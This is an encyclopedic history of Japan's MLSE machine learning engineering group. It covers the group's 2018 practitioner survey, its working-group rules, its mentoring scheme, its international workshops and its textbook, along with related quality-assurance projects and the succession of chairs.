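In June and July 2018, a few weeks after the kickoff, MLSE ran an online questionnaire to find out whether other engineers had the problems its founders had described. It received 278 valid answers. Ishikawa and Yoshioka published a paper on the results in 2019, and an NII poster on dependable machine learning gives many of the figures.

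The organisers advertised the questionnaire to MLSE's community and software engineering groups, on mailing lists for AI researchers and data scientists, and on social media. Manufacturers employed 31% of the respondents, software companies 23%, and information processing and service companies another 23%. Only 6% worked in education. By job, 34% were in research and development and 26% in software development. Although the survey focused heavily on quality, only 2% of respondents, or about six people, worked in quality control or assurance.

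The organisers asked about eight activities: making decisions with customers, preparing training data, designing the architecture, testing, operation, debugging, updating and project management. For each one, respondents could say they did not know or choose one of four answers:

- Existing ways of thinking hardly apply, so engineers need fundamentally different ones.
- Existing ways of thinking apply, but the methods and tools are still immature.
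- Specialised methods and tools are already usable to some extent.
- The usual methods and tools are enough.

The survey's scale was useful because it separated a lack of ideas from a lack of tools. Respondents could agree with the January 2018 abstract's claim about existing methods or choose a milder answer. Agreeing was less radical than it sounds because, according to a note, a "new" way of thinking could be one that somebody had already proposed but few people used. Ishikawa and Yoshioka found that making decisions with customers was among the hardest activities, which fits Ishikawa's earlier complaints about contracts.

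Respondents also chose the qualities that had mattered in their past projects and those they expected to matter in future ones.

| Quality | Past projects | Future projects |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing or explainable output | 71.0% | 64.7% |
| Coping with varied input | 37.6% | 39.0% |
| Appealing, interesting or varied output | 29.0% | 32.0% |
| Long-term maintenance and response to change | 27.3% | 43.9% |
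| Safety | 16.3% | 26.4% |
| Security | 11.4% | 23.0% |
| Privacy | 10.2% | 17.5% |

Explainable output ranked first both times. Maintenance rose the most, probably because many respondents had built trial systems but had not yet needed to keep one running for years. Safety mattered in only about one in six past projects, so most of these engineers were not building the self-driving cars that the founders often discussed in their talks.

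The two columns cover slightly different groups of people. The percentages are consistent with 245 answers about past projects and 269 about future ones, presumably because some respondents had not worked on a project yet. The number of people choosing maintenance rose by 51, from 67 to 118, so the about 24 extra respondents cannot explain the whole increase.

The sample is a bigger problem, because people chose whether to answer, and many heard about the survey through a group that existed because its members found machine learning hard to engineer. The results therefore can't be used to estimate what share of Japanese engineers had these difficulties. They are better evidence of which difficulties mattered most to people already interested in the subject.

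Multiple-choice answers also show little about why something is hard, and there was little follow-up. The NII poster describes interviews in February 2019 at four companies, two that built machine learning systems and two that commissioned them. All four judged data and models case by case and had no general standard. The interviewers also heard about a problem the founders had rarely mentioned, how to hand a system over to the people who will maintain it. In an ordinary project, developers keep design documents and test data for the maintainers in an agreed form. Nobody had good guidance on what to keep for a learned system.

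In *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024) later surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries and also analysed the problems that respondents described in their own words. Their sample is smaller than MLSE's, but their results depend much less on how companies in one country write contracts. MLSE's survey is still valuable as an early record of what engineers were worried about in the year the group began.

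### Working groups and camps

Small working groups, each focused on one problem, did much of MLSE's detailed work. Maruyama's 2022 slides list groups on operations, fairness, data quality, security and the development process. The groups reported to the other members at a summer camp, a multi-day meeting that also had talks and posters.

The clearest account of how a working group starts is a much later application, *MLSE WG開設申請書* (Maruyama, 2024). Maruyama applied on 31 October 2024 to open a group on optimization, the search for the best solution to a problem. He argued that large language models basically imitate the past, and that finding new knowledge would take better search methods. In standard optimization, the goal and the set of allowed solutions stay fixed, but Maruyama wanted methods that could change both during the search. For example, a chemist looking for a stronger drug might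 discover a side effect halfway through and have to redefine what counts as a good drug.

He proposed that the group first classify existing ideas from fields such as control theory and dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by breaking it into smaller ones. It would then collect knowledge from psychology, sociology, law and ecology about adapting to surprises. Finally, it would propose a new framework and publish it as a paper or book.

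Maruyama planned to recruit core members at the winter camp in February 2025 and hold study sessions until May with outside experts, including a law professor and a population geneticist. In June the core members would decide whether the project was worth continuing. If it was, they would run a half-day programme at the summer camp in July.

The application form also sets out MLSE's rules:

- A working group needs a goal that it can probably reach within three years, and it closes when it reaches that goal.
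- The steering committee reviews every group once a year, around the summer camp, and can close one that shows too few results.
- A new group gets no money until the next financial year, which starts in April, and has to apply for it separately.
- A group may not exist just to benefit one person or company, for instance by advertising a product.

These are sensible rules for a society with many members from competing companies. The time limit also makes it harder for a group to continue out of habit. But three years is a short time for volunteers without a budget to work on some of the founders' questions, such as how to specify a dataset. The form dates from 2024, so the groups of 2018 and 2019 may have worked under looser rules.

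In a later note planning his group's session for the 2025 summer camp, Maruyama wrote that the group had started the previous December and had since interviewed experts in mathematical optimization, materials research and control engineering. The half-day programme had shrunk to a session of 45 or 90 minutes.

Working groups also changed as the technology did. Asei Sugiyama listed his affiliation as the machine learning operations group in his July 2025 slides. In his slides that September, for a talk about compiling best practices for generative AI, he listed it as a group called GenAIOps.

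### Discussion online and help with papers

Between meetings, members talked on Slack. In April 2022, for example, Rick Kobayashi announced a three-part Japanese translation of extracts from an AI bias report by the US standards agency NIST, and Takeo Imai passed on a call for papers from a software engineering conference that MLSE planned to support (Kobayashi and Imai, 2022).

Imai also announced MLSE Early Birds, a mentoring scheme for researchers in Japan who wanted to publish at international conferences. They could submit a paper at any stage of completion by 19 May, and several mentors would return comments by 23 June. The mentors did not accept or reject papers, and MLSE did not publish the drafts. Researchers could also give a 15-minute talk at the summer camp (30 June to 2 July), followed by up to 30 minutes of discussion about how to get the work accepted.

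Imai listed 13 confirmed mentors: four each from machine learning and software engineering, three from programming languages and two from computer systems. Ten of them worked at universities or public research institutes, whereas most participants in the 2018 meetings came from companies. The scheme also addressed a practical difficulty with papers that span two fields, which is that reviewers in either field may find them unfamiliar.

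### Work abroad

MLSE looked for partners overseas in its first year. Its closest overseas partner was SEMLA (Software Engineering for Machine Learning Applications), an initiative at Polytechnique Montréal in Canada. MLSE held a seminar with SEMLA's founders. This was most likely the December 2018 seminar at NII, since two researchers from Montréal were helping to run a workshop in Japan that month. The seminar announcement names Smart SE, a training programme for working engineers, as co-host.

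The workshop took place in Nara on 4 December 2018, alongside the Asia-Pacific Software Engineering Conference. Ishikawa and Yoshioka organised it with Foutse Khomh and Giuliano Antoniol from Montréal. On the workshop's web page (2018), they gave examples of what could go wrong, including an Uber self-driving car that hit a pedestrian. Its sensors had detected her, but the software reportedly treated the detection as a false alarm.

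*Summary of iMLSE-18* (Ishikawa, Khomh and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers submitted only three papers to the event. At least three reviewers read each one, and the organisers accepted two. Both were about problems that the founders had already raised. Naoto Sato and colleagues proposed a simpler way to evaluate how additional training affects a network, since the difficulty of doing this makes regression testing hard. Maruyama's paper was about guaranteeing that a network's outputs stay within a permitted range, such as above absolute zero for a temperature converter.

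Junji Hashimoto and Imai gave shorter talks on work in progress. Imai spoke about deep learning compilers, which translate a model into a form a particular machine can run efficiently, and discussed what it should mean for the translated model to be "equivalent" to the original. Jianjun Zhao of Kyushu University gave the invited talk on testing deep learning systems, a subject he had already published on at leading conferences. In the final session, Susumu Tokumoto of Fujitsu, Hideto Ogawa of Hitachi and Maruyama described problems from industry.

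The same few people did much of the talking. Maruyama wrote one of the two accepted papers and Ogawa co-wrote the other, and both spoke again in the final session. But many in the audience at this first international workshop were new to the subject, and they asked why the existing methods were not enough, as Maeda had at the JST workshop a year earlier. Ishikawa and colleagues reported that, at the end of 2018, there was no consensus on how the field differed from ordinary software engineering, or on what was possible with a model nobody could inspect. They concluded that participants first had to exchange their understanding of the field.

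*Evidence-based Security and Privacy and Machine Learning Systems Engineering* (Yoshioka, Washizaki and colleagues, 2021) contains the papers from the event and from a security workshop held the same day. It went online in February 2021, more than two years after the event, as volume 2809 of CEUR-WS, a free online series of workshop proceedings.

In 2019 MLSE held an international symposium. There was also a Shonan meeting on machine learning systems engineering that year, one of the small residential seminars that NII runs near Kamakura for invited researchers. Maruyama's 2022 slides date the Shonan meeting to November, but its programme appears to list October. The programme is probably right, because participants needed it to know when to attend, and the slides also give the wrong month for the kickoff.

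### The magazine issue and the book

Japanese engineers were more likely to come across the group's ideas in print. The special issue that Nogayama and Maruyama edited in January 2019 went to members of a large computing society, so it could reach people who would not have come to a machine learning meetup. Magazine articles also suited a young field because they could describe problems without having to solve them.

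In 2022, Kodansha published *機械学習工学* ("Machine Learning Engineering"), a textbook edited by Ishikawa and Maruyama. Its topics include design patterns, quality, ethics and contracts, and are close to the problems that engineers had brought to the first meetups. The textbook was a step towards the systematic body of knowledge that the founders had promised.

### What members did elsewhere

MLSE's members also worked in other organisations, and that work is easily mistaken for MLSE's own. The projects QAML, QA4AI and Engineerable AI in particular overlapped with the group.

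QAML was a research project on the quality of machine learning systems, led by Yoshioka. JST accepted it for funding in the 2018 financial year. The NII poster lists 18 people from industry, at companies including Denso, Hitachi and Preferred Networks, and 16 from universities and research institutes. They worked in four teams: requirements and design, testing and verification, research strategy, and spreading the technology. Ishikawa was one of the team leaders. QAML shared people and interests with MLSE, but it had research funding and a fixed set of participants, while anyone could join MLSE's discussions.

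Some of the research on the poster deals with the testing problems the founders had described. In one example, engineers add artificial variations to the training data, and a model's overall accuracy rises from 78% to 82%, but the kinds of image it handles badly change and become more numerous.

This can happen because an average hides small groups. In an invented test of 1,000 road images, 900 are clear and 100 are foggy:

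| | Clear images correct | Foggy images correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 700 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 78% |
| New model | 760 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 82% |

The new model is better overall, but it fails on 40 foggy images, while the old one failed on 20. To address this, the researchers labeled each test image with attributes such as the weather and time of day, and wrote down what the dataset should contain, such as 2,000 misty images. Testers can then measure accuracy for each condition and compare it with what the customer needs. The method still depends on somebody thinking of conditions such as fog in advance, and the researchers were working on ways to include features the model relies on.

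They also adapted the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers break a broad claim, such as "the car recognises pedestrians reliably", into smaller ones, such as "the car recognises pedestrians reliably in fog", and support each with experiments. For a learned system, they would mark the claims they cannot yet support as open and keep checking the others against data from actual use. For requirements, the researchers suggested starting with low-risk, easy-to-learn services. A vehicle might first drive inside a factory, then around a company's grounds, and only later on public roads. Nakajima had given similar advice in NII Today.

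QA4AI, a consortium that writes guidelines for assuring the quality of AI products, published its first guidelines in May 2019, about a year after MLSE's kickoff. They group the questions a team should ask under five headings: data integrity, model robustness, system quality, process agility and customer expectation. The last heading covers Ishikawa's concern about clients. Some people took part in both groups, but the guidelines belong to the consortium, and the NII poster lists its work separately from MLSE's.

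Ishikawa later led Engineerable AI, another JST-funded project, to develop techniques for building high-quality machine learning systems. The funding of this project and QAML suggests that the founders at least partly succeeded in making their case for public research money. MLSE probably helped by putting the researchers in contact with companies, but it is hard to say how much, because many of them knew each other before the group existed.

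### The chairs

Ishikawa was MLSE's first chair and held the post in September 2018, when NII Today published his interview. His successor was Imai, whom JSSST's directory still listed as chair in April 2025. The handover took place sometime between those dates. Imai was the contact for Early Birds in 2022, but he may not have been chair yet.

The second handover, from Imai to Asei Sugiyama of Citadel AI, probably took place between September 2025 and May 2026. Sugiyama mentioned only a working group when he introduced himself in September, but his slides of 29 May gave his role as chair of MLSE.
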